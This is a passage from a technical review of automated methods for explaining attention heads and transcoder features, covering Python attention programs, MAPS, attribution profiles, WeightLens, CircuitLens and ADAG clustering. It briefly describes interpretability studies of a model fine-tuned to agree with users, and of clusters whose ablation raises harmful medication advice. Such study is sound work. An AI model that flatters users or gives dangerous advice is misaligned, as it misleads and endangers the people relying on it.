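```
IoU = m / (2 − m)
```

Hayes and colleagues report a mean IoU of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B. By this formula, those scores correspond to about 82%, 85% and 88% of attention in the right place. An appendix gives lower means for GPT-2 (61%) and TinyLlama (67%), so the exact figures are uncertain. BERT, whose heads can also attend to later tokens, did clearly worse than the other three.

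### Replacing heads with their programs

Hayes and colleagues also tested programs by substituting them for part of the head. While the model was running, they overwrote a head's attention weights with the program's matrix and left the rest of the head unchanged. They started with the heads whose programs fitted best. Doing this to 25% of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average across the three models other than BERT.

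They compared this with two controls. In the first, each head got a program from a different category, such as a grammatical program in place of one that attends to the first token. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before they had replaced a tenth of the heads. This shows the model is sensitive to the pattern. But this control is easy to beat, because a head with the wrong pattern keeps writing irrelevant information into the residual stream.

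Setting a head's output to zero is a fairer comparison. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, zeroing heads did more damage than replacing them with programs at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two had indistinguishable effects until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or zeroed. Hayes and colleagues conclude that the TinyLlama heads the programs fit best are mostly ones that barely affect the model's performance.

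They also tested the edited models on six multiple-choice benchmarks and found little loss with 30–40% of the heads replaced. They infer from this that the programs almost completely capture the function of those heads, which seems too strong. Deleting heads worked about as well as replacing them on the same benchmarks until roughly half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama, so the small loss doesn't show that the programs are right. The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama-3B are better evidence, though they come from the same kind of children's stories that the explainer was shown.

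### How much of the score comes from the first token?

Many heads put most of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Researchers call this an attention sink. Attention weights have to sum to 1, so a head must attend somewhere even when no token is relevant to its function, and a common interpretation is that the first token receives this unneeded attention. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) cites a measurement by Barbero and colleagues that almost 80% of the attention in Llama-3 405B goes to the marker at the start of the text.

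A one-line program that always attends to the first token would score 0.8/1.2 = 67% on a head like that, close to the reported means. The comparison is rough because the 405B model is over a hundred times larger than any that Hayes and colleagues studied. But they report that first-token programs are the best fit for a substantial fraction of GPT-2's heads, and that a small set of recurring programs dominates Llama-3B. Their baselines are a random token in each row, one random token for the whole sentence, and uniform attention. Without a baseline that always chooses the first token, it's hard to tell how much the other programs add.

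An explanation of a circuit needs to capture rare attention entries that barely affect a score averaged over all tokens. In an invented example using the eight-token Dallas prompt, a head attends only to the first token from each of the first seven, then at "is" puts 0.8 of its attention on "Dallas" and 0.2 on the first token. The first-token program gets 7.2 of the 8 rows' worth of attention right, for an IoU of 7.2/8.8 = 82%, which is above the mean for every model in the study. But it misses the only thing the head does for the answer, which is to fetch information from "Dallas".

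### Who wrote the best program?

The program that the explainer wrote for a head was the best fit for only 6 of GPT-2's 144 heads and one of TinyLlama's 704. For the rest, a program written for another head fitted better. These counts exaggerate the problem, because a few general programs can be the best fit for hundreds of heads, though each was written for only one. The differences in score are more worrying. In TinyLlama, the program that the explainer wrote after looking at a head's attention had a mean IoU of 28%, compared with 67% for the best program in the library for that head. In GPT-2, the figures were 46% and 61%.

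The result therefore comes more from searching a large library than from the explainer recognising a pattern in the examples. This is fine for someone who only wants an accurate program, but it suggests that a language model asked to look at one head's attention and write a label, with no library to search, would often get it wrong. It may also help explain why some of the programs Hayes and colleagues show contain invented structure, such as one for a BERT head that includes diagonal attention the head doesn't have.

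A program also covers only the QK half of the head. During replacement, the model still uses the head's original OV circuit, so the program doesn't have to predict what the head copies. Two heads that attend from "is" to "Dallas" would get the same program even if one copied "Texas" and the other copied the fact that the word is a name. A program's only input is the text, so it also can't use what earlier layers have written at a token, which determined the attention in the Zambia example from HeadVis.

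### Roles read from features

A description of a head can include its output by naming the features the head writes. Kissane and colleagues did this by hand for GPT-2 Small, inspecting the top ten features of every head. For head 8.1, for instance, all ten involved attending to an earlier preposition and promoting it again.

The most useful result was a new hypothesis about two heads in layer 5, 5.1 and 5.5, that had looked redundant. Both can correctly be labelled "induction heads", but that label leaves out a difference between them. The features of 5.1 were mostly active where several tokens in a row had occurred before, while for 5.5 a single repeated token was enough. The researchers then altered natural examples with long repeats so that only one token still matched. The induction score, which measures how strongly a head attends to the token after the earlier match, fell from about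 0.55 to 0.05 for 5.1 but stayed at about 0.45 for 5.5.

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, used an algorithm instead of a human reader. They trained an autoencoder on the output of every head in GPT-2 Small and looked for pairs of input features that would activate each output feature. In a useful pair, the QK circuit makes the first feature, at the current token, attend strongly to the second, at an earlier token, and the value part of the head turns the second into the output feature. For one output feature in the first layer, the best pair was "then" at the current token and "If" earlier. This gives the rule "If ... then", which researchers call a skip-gram.

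The rules were tested on 100 features per head, by using them to predict whether a feature was active on a given text. Most features could be described well with around 100 rules each, though the rules did worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy, since it compared the texts that activated a feature most with texts that didn't activate it at all. A list of 100 rules is also much longer than a label, and someone would still have to summarise it.

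A feature's strongest examples don't show what suppresses it. One feature was active at the end of web addresses, after "://" and "com", but if the word "twitter" appeared in the text, the head attended to "twitter" instead and the feature's activation fell. Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule, and find signs of such rules in more than a quarter of features even in the first layer. For some first-layer features, they added one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of a text, and the activation fell further with each copy. An explainer given only the strongest examples will write something like "ends of web addresses", because those examples don't include the exceptions.

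They also found features that depend on counts. One became more active the more often "games" had occurred in the text. An explainer would probably label it a feature for games, and that label would predict roughly where the feature is active but not how strongly.

### Roles read from weights

All the methods so far depend on a sample of text, and a head may do something else on texts outside the sample. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, avoid this by working from the weights alone, with a method called MAPS. They ask what the head would promote if it attended to a given token and copied from that token's embedding, the vector with which the model first represents it:

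```
M(s, t) = u_tᵀ · W_OV · e_s
```

Here *e_s* is the embedding of the source token *s*, and *u_t* is the vector the model uses to compute the logit of token *t*. If *M*("France", "Paris") is among the highest values in the row for "France", and the same is true of other countries and their capitals, the head probably maps countries to capitals. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, *M* has about 2.5 billion entries per head, too many for a person to read.

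The first of two ways to use the table is to start from a known relation, such as country to capital or verb to past tense, and count how many pairs rank near the top of their rows. Elhelo and Geva tested 20 relations in six models, and counted a head as implementing a relation if at least 15% of the pairs ranked that high. When they removed the 75 highest-scoring heads for capitals from Pythia 12B, accuracy on prompts such as "The capital of France is" fell from 97% to 0%. Removing 75 random heads left it at 95%, and removing the capital heads did no harm on two other tasks, which makes the evidence unusually specific. The effect was often weaker in Llama-3.1 70B, where accuracy fell from 84% to 29% on capitals and only from 96% to 90% on countries' languages.

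The second way uses an explainer model, GPT-4o. For each head, GPT-4o received the 30 tokens whose embeddings the OV circuit amplifies most, with the five tokens that each one maps to, and was asked to describe the pattern or answer that there was none. One head in Pythia 6.9B mapped "week" to "month" and "month" to "year", and GPT-4o described it as extending periods of time. A head in GPT-2 XL connected "Jedi" with "lightsaber" and "Klingon" with "starship". GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in these two models. The share was 60–96% in the middle and upper layers and 20–60% in the early and last ones.

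The explainer should see pairs of input and output tokens. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) projected heads onto the vocabulary without input tokens, and found the top tokens partly interpretable, but not enough to infer a head's specific function. For example, a list with "month", "year" and "decade" suggests that a head relates to time, but pairs such as "month" → "year" and "year" → "decade" show that it maps a unit of time to the next longer one.

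Five graduate students checked GPT-4o's answers for 272 heads. In 80% of cases, it was right about whether the head had a pattern. Most of its errors (87%) were descriptions of patterns that the students couldn't see. These errors affected about 17% of the sampled heads, or roughly a quarter of the heads it described. It almost never missed a pattern that did exist, and the students rated fewer than 2% of its descriptions as poor. The main problem was that it didn't answer "unclear" often enough, so asking several times and comparing the answers might help, as Elhelo and Geva suggest.

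MAPS ignores the QK circuit, so it has the opposite gap from the Python programs. Judging by its weights, head 8.11 in GPT-2 Small promotes the same name in 88% of the name-copying pairs. It did so in only 23% of cases on the prompt "This is a document about" followed by a name, but in 92% on a prompt that lists names being copied ("John->John"). Whether the head copies a name depends on where it attends, which the table can't show. The table also leaves out anything that single tokens can't express, such as position in the sentence.

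### Giving the weights to a stronger model

In the studies above, people decided how to turn the weights into something a language model could read. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, let the explainer decide. He gave Claude Opus 5.5 a Python session with the weights of three small character-level language models, one trained on Python code, one on English and one on Japanese in Latin letters. Each had 24 heads. Kundu had removed the embeddings, so the MAPS calculation was impossible, and the rules forbade running any part of the network. The experiment is part of a replication of Takehi and colleagues' work with GPT-6 Astra.

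Claude was asked to find the induction heads and the heads that attend to the previous token. It multiplied out each head's QK and OV matrices, then checked which later heads could read what earlier heads had written. Each model had one head with an induction score above the threshold, and Claude named it in all 15 runs. But it often added other heads from the same layer with much lower scores, so its mean F1 was 0.70. F1 combines missed heads and false alarms, and is 1 for a perfect list. For previous-token heads, the mean F1 was 0.78. Claude never found the strongest previous-token head in the Python model because it had concluded that such heads must be in the first layer.

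This is impressive, but induction heads are a well-known mechanism and Claude had a specific pattern to look for. It was much worse at describing what the models had learned from their data, and answered "English" every time it was asked for the training language. Weights alone may therefore be enough to recognise a known type of head, but this experiment doesn't test whether they are enough to discover an unfamiliar one, like the odd-one-out head in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

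### What each description can predict

Suppose a head carries information about Texas from "Dallas" to "is", and someone wants to predict what it will do when the prompt mentions Oakland instead. Their prediction will depend on the kind of description they have.

| Method | Evidence | What the description can predict | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neo and colleagues | Texts on which the head is active or inactive | Whether the head will help to activate one neuron | Where the head attends, and its effects on other neurons |
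| Hayes and colleagues | Attention patterns | How the head will divide its attention in a new sentence | What the head copies |
| Friedman and colleagues | QK and value weights, combined with features | Whether one output feature will be active | What the output feature means |
| Elhelo and Geva | OV weights and token embeddings | What the head will promote if it attends to a given token | Whether it will attend to that token |

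A good program would predict that the head attends to "Oakland", and a good MAPS description might predict that it then promotes words related to California. Neither is enough to predict "Sacramento". The rules of Friedman and colleagues come closest to covering both what the head attends to and what it promotes, but each rule ends in a numbered feature that still needs a label.

Another approach is to train a model to report on activations directly. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) points out that earlier methods of this kind, which read the activation at a single token, can't report attention weights, since every weight depends on several tokens. It has the model report attention weights.

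Another of Kundu's experiments shows how far apart the two halves can be. He fine-tuned three pairs of small Gemma models on the same questions, each of which included an answer suggested by the user. In each pair, one model learned to answer correctly and the other to agree with the user. This time, Claude also had the embeddings. From the weights alone, it identified the agreeable model in 6 of 6 runs and traced the difference to late heads, in layers 16 and 17, whose OV circuits copied answer letters more strongly. When it could also look at attention patterns on prompts it had written, it again identified the agreeable model every time, but named heads in layers 11 and 12 instead.

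Kundu checked the named heads on 200 new prompts by measuring how much more they attended to the user's suggestion in the agreeable model than in the other one. All the heads that Claude had found with the attention tool passed, and none of the heads it had found from weights did. But Claude had claimed that the heads in the second group copy letters, which an attention test can't confirm or refute, and Kundu didn't ablate them to find out.

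## Can a feature be explained by what it is connected to?

The passages where a feature is most active show when it activates, but not what causes it to activate or what it changes later. On the Dallas prompt, six Texas features are active at "Dallas", and the model produces its answer one token later. We can't tell from the label "Texas (state)" whether the word "state" in the prompt helped activate them, or whether they made "Austin" more likely.

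Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, call such labels correlational. They argue that even an accurate label can't specify what would change in the model's computation if someone suppressed the feature. Patel and colleagues list a related limitation of their own pipeline, which labels features from text and promoted tokens but ignores which features drive others. On arithmetic prompts, its supernode labels were too coarse to capture known structure.

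The edges of an attribution graph contain some of the missing information. One can use them to trace a feature back to the input tokens and forward to the candidate outputs, or to describe it through the labels of the features directly connected to it.

### Attribution profiles

Arora and colleagues take the end-to-end route in ADAG, an automatic pipeline that they ran mainly on the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each neuron on each prompt, it computes an attribution profile, which consists of two lists:

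```
Attr(f)_i    = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i      (one number per input token i)
Contrib(f)_j = f · ∂y_j/∂f        (one number per candidate output j)
```

Here *f* is the neuron's activation, *x_i* is the embedding of token *i*, and *y_j* is the logit of candidate *j*. Each entry multiplies one quantity by a gradient, the rate at which another quantity changes with it. The input list therefore estimates how much of the activation came from each token, and the output list estimates how much of each logit came from the neuron. The formulas work equally well for transcoder features.

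Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Texas feature has an activation of 5 at "Dallas", and that each unit of activation adds 0.24 to the logit for "Austin". Its contribution to "Austin" is then 5 × 0.24 = 1.2. The full profile might look like the upper row of this table, with a "say Austin" feature below it for comparison:

| Feature | Input attribution | Output contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, at "Dallas" | Dallas 4.1, state 0.5, capital 0.1 | Austin +1.2, Texas +0.9, Sacramento −0.3 |
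| say Austin, at "is" | Dallas 2.2, capital 1.9, state 0.4 | Austin +2.8, Texas −0.2, Sacramento −0.1 |

Both features promote "Austin", but only the "say Austin" feature depends much on the word "capital". Its most activating texts might not reveal this, because the feature is active at "is".

The gradients add up every route from the model's input to the feature and from the feature to the output, including routes through other neurons and through the OV circuits of heads. Attention stays frozen, as in an attribution graph, so a profile leaves out any effect that a feature has on where heads attend. Liu and Deng look for such effects in the weights by applying the query and key matrices of the next layer's heads to the vector that a feature writes. Arora and colleagues suggest adding QK attributions to the profile as another list, but haven't tried it.

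### How far back and how far ahead

Arora and colleagues use the term locality bias for the assumption that a feature's representation at the token where it is active is enough to describe it. They tested this assumption on 128 randomly chosen neurons from each layer of the Llama model. For each neuron, they found the 20 strongest examples in 1,000 web documents, cut to 128 tokens each, and measured how much of the input attribution fell on nearby tokens. The eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. In later layers, a growing share of the attribution came from tokens further back.

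For the output side, they searched 100 documents for the neuron in each layer that contributed most to each actual next token. In the earliest layer, that neuron was at an earlier position than the prediction more than half the time. The usual list of promoted tokens, which comes from comparing what a neuron writes with the output vocabulary, can't show these delayed effects.

In later layers, most of the input attribution goes to the marker at the start of the text, probably because it serves as an attention sink. Arora and colleagues exclude this marker, so their measurements for these layers describe only how the remaining minority of the attribution is divided.

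Labels written from passages can still be right, because an explainer that reads a whole passage also sees the distant tokens. But the usual highlighting marks the token where the neuron is active, so the explainer has to guess which earlier tokens mattered. An attribution profile marks those earlier tokens.

### Turning profiles into labels

ADAG clusters neurons by their profiles and labels each cluster. To write a label, it averages the profiles within the cluster, then describes the two lists separately.

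For the input list, the explainer is a small Llama model that other researchers fine-tuned to describe neurons. It receives the prompts with the high-attribution tokens in double braces and writes a description. A second fine-tuned model, the simulator, uses the description to predict each token's attribution, rather than the neuron's activation as in ordinary simulation. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual attributions.

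For the output list, Claude Haiku 4.5 receives each prompt with its candidate next tokens and a contribution from −10 to 10 for each candidate. It writes a description, then predicts the contributions from that description alone. Most of the candidates don't appear in the text, so a method that only highlights tokens in a passage can't show them.

The pipeline generates several input descriptions and several output descriptions, keeps the highest-scoring one of each, and has Claude Opus 4.6 condense the two into a label of one to three words. In a run on questions about the capitals of US states, one cluster had the input description "the word 'capital'" and an output description about promoting the first word of a capital's name. The cluster's role is clear from the two together but not from either alone.

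Other descriptions are much worse. The input description for a North Carolina cluster begins with the nonsense word "mustacheardownloader", and the one for the Dallas and Texas cluster includes "hard drinks" among its examples of locations. Both scored higher than the alternatives, so even a lot of noise in a description evidently does little to lower its score from the simulator. The short labels aren't very stable. The paper prints two sets for what appear to be the same clusters, and cluster 36 is labeled "Los Angeles California" in one and "state tokens" in the other.

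### The comparison with a human annotator

Arora and colleagues compared the explainer with an expert annotator on eight groups of neurons that researchers had put together by hand for the Dallas question in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. The annotator described each group using the same evidence given to the explainer, and the same simulators scored both sets of descriptions.

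| Group | Input, human | Input, model | Output, human | Output, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Dallas | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| state | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| capital | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| location | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| say Austin | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| say a location | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| say a capital | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.73 |

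On average, the person and the model described inputs about equally well (0.779 and 0.774), but the model described outputs much better (0.812, against 0.648 for the person). The person did better on the inputs of all three "say" groups, where the cause of the activity is often less obvious than a single word like "Dallas".

However, the model's score in each cell is the best of 20 attempts, selected using the same simulator that produced the score. The person wrote one description and could not test it on the simulator. Arora and colleagues report substantial gains from raising the number of input descriptions from 5 to 20, so with one attempt each, the person would probably have scored higher than the model on inputs.

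The output result is harder to dismiss because the gap is 0.16. But Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the model's descriptions and graded everyone's, so its own wording may have been easier for it to use. The grading also used the same prompts from which it had written its descriptions. The comparison is good evidence that sampling and selection can produce descriptions from which a simulator can reconstruct a profile, but weak evidence that a model understands these neurons better than an expert does.

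### Reading a feature through its neighbours

An attribution profile shows which input tokens drive a feature and which outputs it promotes, but not the steps in between. On the Dallas prompt, a feature for the city and a feature for the state could have almost the same profile, since "Dallas" drives both and both promote "Austin". The labels of the features upstream and downstream of each might distinguish them. If the "Dallas" features receive input directly from the token, and another feature receives input from them and feeds "say Austin", that feature more plausibly represents Texas.

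Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, tried to identify features from their connections, without looking at any activating text. They could do this because, when one transcoder feature acts on another at the same token without passing through an attention head, the weight of the edge between them is the dot product of the vector the source writes and the vector the target reads. This weight is the same in every text, and only the source's activation changes. A similar product with the token embeddings shows which words would drive a feature directly.

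They picked random features from the ninth of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. For each one, they could compute activations and connections on a passage, but could refer to the passage and its tokens only by number. One feature was strongly active at token 37 of a passage, where it received input from first-layer features that respond to semicolons. Through attention heads, it also received input from earlier tokens, where the active features included one for years such as 1973 and one for an opening bracket. A seventh-layer feature also contributed. Its strongest connections were to one feature for Eastern European surnames and another for English surnames, so it was probably a general surname feature.

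This suggested a semicolon inside an academic citation. The researchers looked at the text only after reaching this interpretation, and it contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". They worked blind to avoid confirmation bias, since someone who has already seen the examples may look only for connections that fit them. Many first-layer features respond to a single word, so they reveal much of the hidden text. In six of the case studies, the researchers therefore didn't look at which first-layer features were active on the passage. The successes show what connections can reveal in a small model, but nine case studies are too few to estimate how often the approach works.

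### WeightLens and CircuitLens

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, automated this kind of reasoning. Their WeightLens method needs neither an explainer model nor a collection of text. It goes through the layers in order, and for each feature it does the following:

1. It finds tokens whose embeddings have an unusually strong connection to the feature.
2. It finds earlier features with an unusually strong connection to the feature, and adds their token lists to the candidates.
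3. It runs each candidate token through the model on its own, and keeps only those that activate the feature.

Inherited tokens help explain, for example, a feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B that is active on the word "all". The tokens with the strongest direct connections to this feature are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", but none of them activates it. The feature also receives strong input from a layer 18 feature whose own strongest tokens are "All", "all" and "ALL". WeightLens can pass these tokens on to the layer 20 feature and confirm that they activate it.

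Checking the candidates matters because many strong connections in the weights are irrelevant in practice. Ameisen and colleagues had found the same problem, which they call interference, when they studied the weights of cross-layer transcoders directly. Another Gemma feature responds to insects that live on plants, but one of its strongest connections was to a feature for questions and FAQ pages. WeightLens removed that connection because tokens related to questions and FAQ pages didn't activate the insect feature.

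The check also removes good candidates. A feature in layer 3 is active on Python code that draws plots, and it receives input from an earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted". But neither word activates the layer 3 feature in isolation, so WeightLens discards both and keeps "receptor", which is correct but unrelated to plotting. The method would probably also fail on a "say Austin" feature, because the word "is" activates such a feature only after a question about Texas.

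WeightLens found confirmed tokens for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. On the Gemma features, its mean clarity over the ten layers reported was 0.63, against 0.46 for the descriptions on Neuronpedia. Clarity measures whether a language model, given only the description, can write text that activates the feature. This favours WeightLens, which has already discarded every token that doesn't activate the feature. WeightLens did worse on purity (0.54 against 0.65), which measures whether a feature is active only on text that fits its description, mainly because it misses the contexts in which a feature is active for other reasons.

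CircuitLens, the companion method, handles features that depend on context. It still collects passages that activate the feature, but it uses attributions through attention heads to find which earlier tokens contributed, and masks the rest. It can also let the model continue a passage and mark the new tokens that the feature promoted. It then groups the passages by the features and heads that caused the activation. An explainer model describes each group separately, to cover features with several triggers, and merges the results.

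One Gemma feature was active on names and nouns with no obvious common theme. After masking, the remaining tokens included earlier mentions of the same thing and words like "this" and "former", which suggests that the feature responds to references to something already mentioned. Another feature was active on the word "on" and various verbs, but its main effect was to produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". A label written only from the tokens where these features were active would miss both roles.

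CircuitLens had a mean clarity of 0.62, against 0.43 for a standard method that shows the explainer whole passages, when both used the same 2.3 billion tokens of text. With about a hundredth of the text, and examples from the whole range of activations, CircuitLens matched the standard method's clarity but did worse at describing text on which the feature is reliably active (0.52 against 0.70). So the connections help the explainer, but don't fully make up for seeing fewer examples.

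None of these descriptions predicted a feature's effect on the model's output well. The test scaled or removed a single feature, and a language model judged whether the described concept became more or less common in the output. Mean scores were at or below 0.15 in every layer for both the new and old methods. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suspect that the model has enough redundancy to hide most changes to a single feature. That would make the test harsh, but the results still give no evidence that labels based on connections predict effects better than labels based on text.

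### The circularity problem

Labelling features by their neighbours can become circular. Suppose an analyst labels feature A "Texas" because it feeds feature B, which is labelled "say Austin", but B got that label only because a Texas feature feeds it. The two labels support each other, and there is no other evidence for either. If we changed "Texas" to "California" and "Austin" to "Sacramento" in every label, the labels would fit the connections just as well.

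Some nodes in an attribution graph don't need interpretation, and these can break the circularity. The input tokens are known, so if the token "Dallas" drives feature A, the California interpretation becomes much less plausible. The candidate outputs are known too, so a direct connection from feature B to the logit for "Austin" rules out "say Sacramento".

WeightLens describes features from the first layer upwards, so each description can depend only on tokens and earlier features. This means it can't use the labels of later features, and a mistake in an early layer can spread to later ones. ADAG uses the model's inputs and outputs but no neighbouring features, so its labels can't support one another, but it can't directly show what happens between input and output.

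Several labels may fit a feature even when we know what activates it and what it promotes. A feature that "Dallas" activates and that promotes "Austin" could represent Texas, or it could be part of a memorised link between the two cities. Testing more prompts would help, since a Texas feature should also be active for Houston. It would also help to change the feature and check whether the model's answer changes as expected if the label is right.

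Liu and Deng tested this for features whose weights point to a coherent group of output words, which were about a quarter of the sparse autoencoder features in two Gemma models. In each of several layers, they removed 100 such features one at a time and measured the logit of the word identified from the weights. It changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for control features of similar size. The weights therefore predict a real effect for this easier minority of features. The test covers only a feature's effect on the output, so it can't confirm a label for what activates the feature.

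ADAG's labels fit the effects of interventions on the Dallas question. Setting the "Dallas Texas" cluster to zero reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. When Arora and colleagues removed the cluster labeled "capital city first token", the model answered "Texas" instead.

The labels were less reliable on a prompt that sometimes gets the Llama model to give dangerous advice about taking pills. Without any intervention, 28% of answers were harmful. Removing a cluster called "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, as its label suggests. But removing one called "medication safety deflection" reduced the rate to 0%, and doubling one called "safety refusal trigger" raised it to 66%, both the opposite of what their labels suggest. The labels are based on contributions to the first word of the answer, which may be poor evidence about the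 advice that follows.

Researchers can also intervene before labeling the features. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edits a fact and selects the features whose role in the attribution graph changes, partly to avoid relying on generated descriptions that may be unfaithful. For example, changing Dallas to Oakland should pick out the Texas and California features.

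## How can features be grouped by what they do in the model?

The Dallas graph has 1,182 features, too many for an analyst to describe one by one even if every feature had a good label. Grouping features into supernodes reduces the work, but people have mostly chosen the groups by judgement.

Two recent methods use measurements to decide which features to group. ADAG clusters features whose attribution profiles are similar over a set of related prompts. Probe prompting runs a few specially written prompts through the model and groups features by the tokens on which they are most active.

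### Comparing profiles

To compare two neurons on a prompt, ADAG takes their attribution profiles and calculates the cosine similarity of the input lists (what drove each neuron) and, separately, of the output lists (what each neuron promoted). Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists are proportional, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are exact opposites. ADAG sets negative values to 0 and combines the two numbers with a harmonic mean:

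```
p = max(0, similarity of the input lists)
q = max(0, similarity of the output lists)
s = 2pq / (p + q)        (0 if p and q are both 0)
```

Suppose "Dallas" drives both neurons, giving an input similarity of 0.9, but they promote different answers, giving an output similarity of 0.1. The harmonic mean is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 1.0 = 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5. Two neurons therefore need to be similar in both respects to be clustered together. If one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, their output similarity is negative and *s* is 0, however similar their inputs are. Arora and colleagues wanted to keep such neurons apart because their opposite effects would partly cancel out when someone steers the whole cluster.

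ADAG then averages *s* over all the prompts in which both neurons are part of the circuit. If there are none, the similarity is 0. The average may include only one prompt, which may not be enough to tell two roles apart. The invented profiles given earlier for a Texas feature and a "say Austin" feature have an input similarity of 0.78 and an output similarity of 0.75, so *s* is 0.76. ADAG might well merge them, even though one represents a state and the other promotes a word. Questions about something other than capitals could separate them, but the dataset contains none.

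The averages form a matrix *S* with one row and one column per neuron. ADAG divides the neurons into groups by spectral clustering, which treats *S* as a network and looks for sets of neurons with strong connections to one another and weak connections to the rest. It computes

```
L = I − D^(−1/2) · S · D^(−1/2)
```

where *D* is a diagonal matrix containing each neuron's total similarity to all the others. The *k* eigenvectors of *L* with the smallest eigenvalues give every neuron *k* coordinates, and strongly connected neurons get similar coordinates. An ordinary clustering algorithm, k-means, then sorts the neurons into *k* clusters.

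Arora and colleagues picked the number of clusters, *k*, by hand, using 64 for the questions about state capitals and 20 for the prompts about taking pills. With 64 clusters, there is room for roughly one per state, while with 16, several states would have to share a cluster. Whether a Texas group appears therefore depends partly on *k*.

### How distinct are the clusters?

The silhouette score is a common measure of how well a clustering separates its items. For each item, let *own* be its average distance to the other members of its cluster, and *other* its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

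```
silhouette = (other − own) / max(own, other)
```

An item with an average distance of 0.4 to its own cluster and 0.5 to the nearest other cluster gets a score of (0.5 − 0.4)/0.5 = 0.2. A score near 1 means the item clearly belongs in its cluster, 0 means it is on the border, and a negative score means it is closer to another cluster. The average over all items is the score for the clustering.

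Arora and colleagues measured distance by how much the attribution profiles differ. They added two measures to catch problems that the silhouette score can miss. The first is the variation in cluster size (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which is 0 if all clusters are equally large and nearly 8 if one of 64 clusters contains almost everything. The other is the percentage of pairs within a cluster whose contributions have opposite signs for every candidate answer. With 64 clusters on the state capitals, they found:

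| Method | Silhouette | Variation in size | Opposed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean instead of harmonic | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.5% |
| ADAG without dividing by *D* | 0.20 | 3.05 | 11.7% |
| Ordinary mean, without dividing by *D* | 0.27 | 2.04 | 5.2% |
| k-means on the joined lists | 0.02 | 4.16 | 10.3% |
| Ward clustering on the joined lists | −0.05 | 5.18 | 12.4% |
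| Standard spectral clustering on the joined lists | −0.18 | 7.12 | 22.5% |

The last three rows show standard algorithms run on the input and output lists joined into one. All three do badly, and the last put nearly all the neurons into a single cluster. Arora and colleagues didn't choose the method with the best silhouette score, 0.27, because its clusters vary much more in size and mix more opposed neurons. Dividing by *D* seems to matter more than using the harmonic mean, because once that division is in place, switching from an ordinary mean to a harmonic one improves the results only a little.

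ADAG's score of 0.19 is low in absolute terms, and it is 0.07 with 16 clusters. Many neurons must be almost as close to another cluster as to their own, so the borders between supernodes are less clear than they look in a diagram of labelled boxes. All three measures come from the profiles that ADAG used for clustering. They show that the clusters are reasonably consistent, but not that they match the groups a person would make. The table includes no comparison with hand-made groups.

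### Removing one cluster at a time

Interventions are a more independent test. As described earlier, removing the "Dallas Texas" cluster nearly halved the probability of "Austin". "Oklahoma" gained the most, and "Atlanta" rose to 11.8%. "Oklahoma" is also the first word of "Oklahoma City", so the model may have switched to the capital of a neighbouring state, as one would hope after removing information about Texas.

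Arora and colleagues removed each of 25 clusters separately on this question. For 22 of them, the probability of "Austin" stayed between 94% and 99%. The clusters are similar in size, so this is good evidence that the large drop from removing the "Dallas Texas" cluster comes from what that cluster represents and not from general damage to the model. The other two exceptions both concern capitals. Removing "capital city initiation" lowered "Austin" to 87.9%, and removing "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%.

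Removing the "capital city first token" cluster has the same effect for other states. The model then answered "California" on a California question (87.1%) and "Georgia" on a Georgia question (96.5%), so in all three cases it named the state instead of its capital. Removing clusters for places has less consistent effects. Without "Los Angeles California", "Sacramento" stayed at 89.1%, barely lower than the 93.0% after removing the irrelevant "Hawaii Hilo" cluster. The model can evidently get most of the information it uses about California from elsewhere. Looking only at the Dallas question would overstate how much the model depends on any one cluster for a place.

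The name "Dallas Texas" suggests that ADAG put Dallas and Texas in one cluster, although the hand-made groups for this model separate them. If so, ADAG's graph can't show the step from Dallas to Texas, which is the reason for calling the computation two-step. Other clusters have names like "Iowa Cedar Rapids" and "Oklahoma Tulsa", so this probably isn't an isolated case.

Adding a question about Houston might not help ADAG distinguish a Texas neuron from a Dallas neuron. The Houston circuit should include the Texas neuron but not the Dallas neuron. However, ADAG averages only over prompts where both neurons are present, so it would skip the Houston question. Counting a missing neuron as evidence against similarity would address this, but it would also penalise neurons that narrowly missed the threshold for inclusion in a circuit.

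### Grouping by probe prompts

Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, introduced a method that starts from a single attribution graph and doesn't need a dataset of similar questions. He revised it with Gonçalo Paulo in June 2026. It works as follows:

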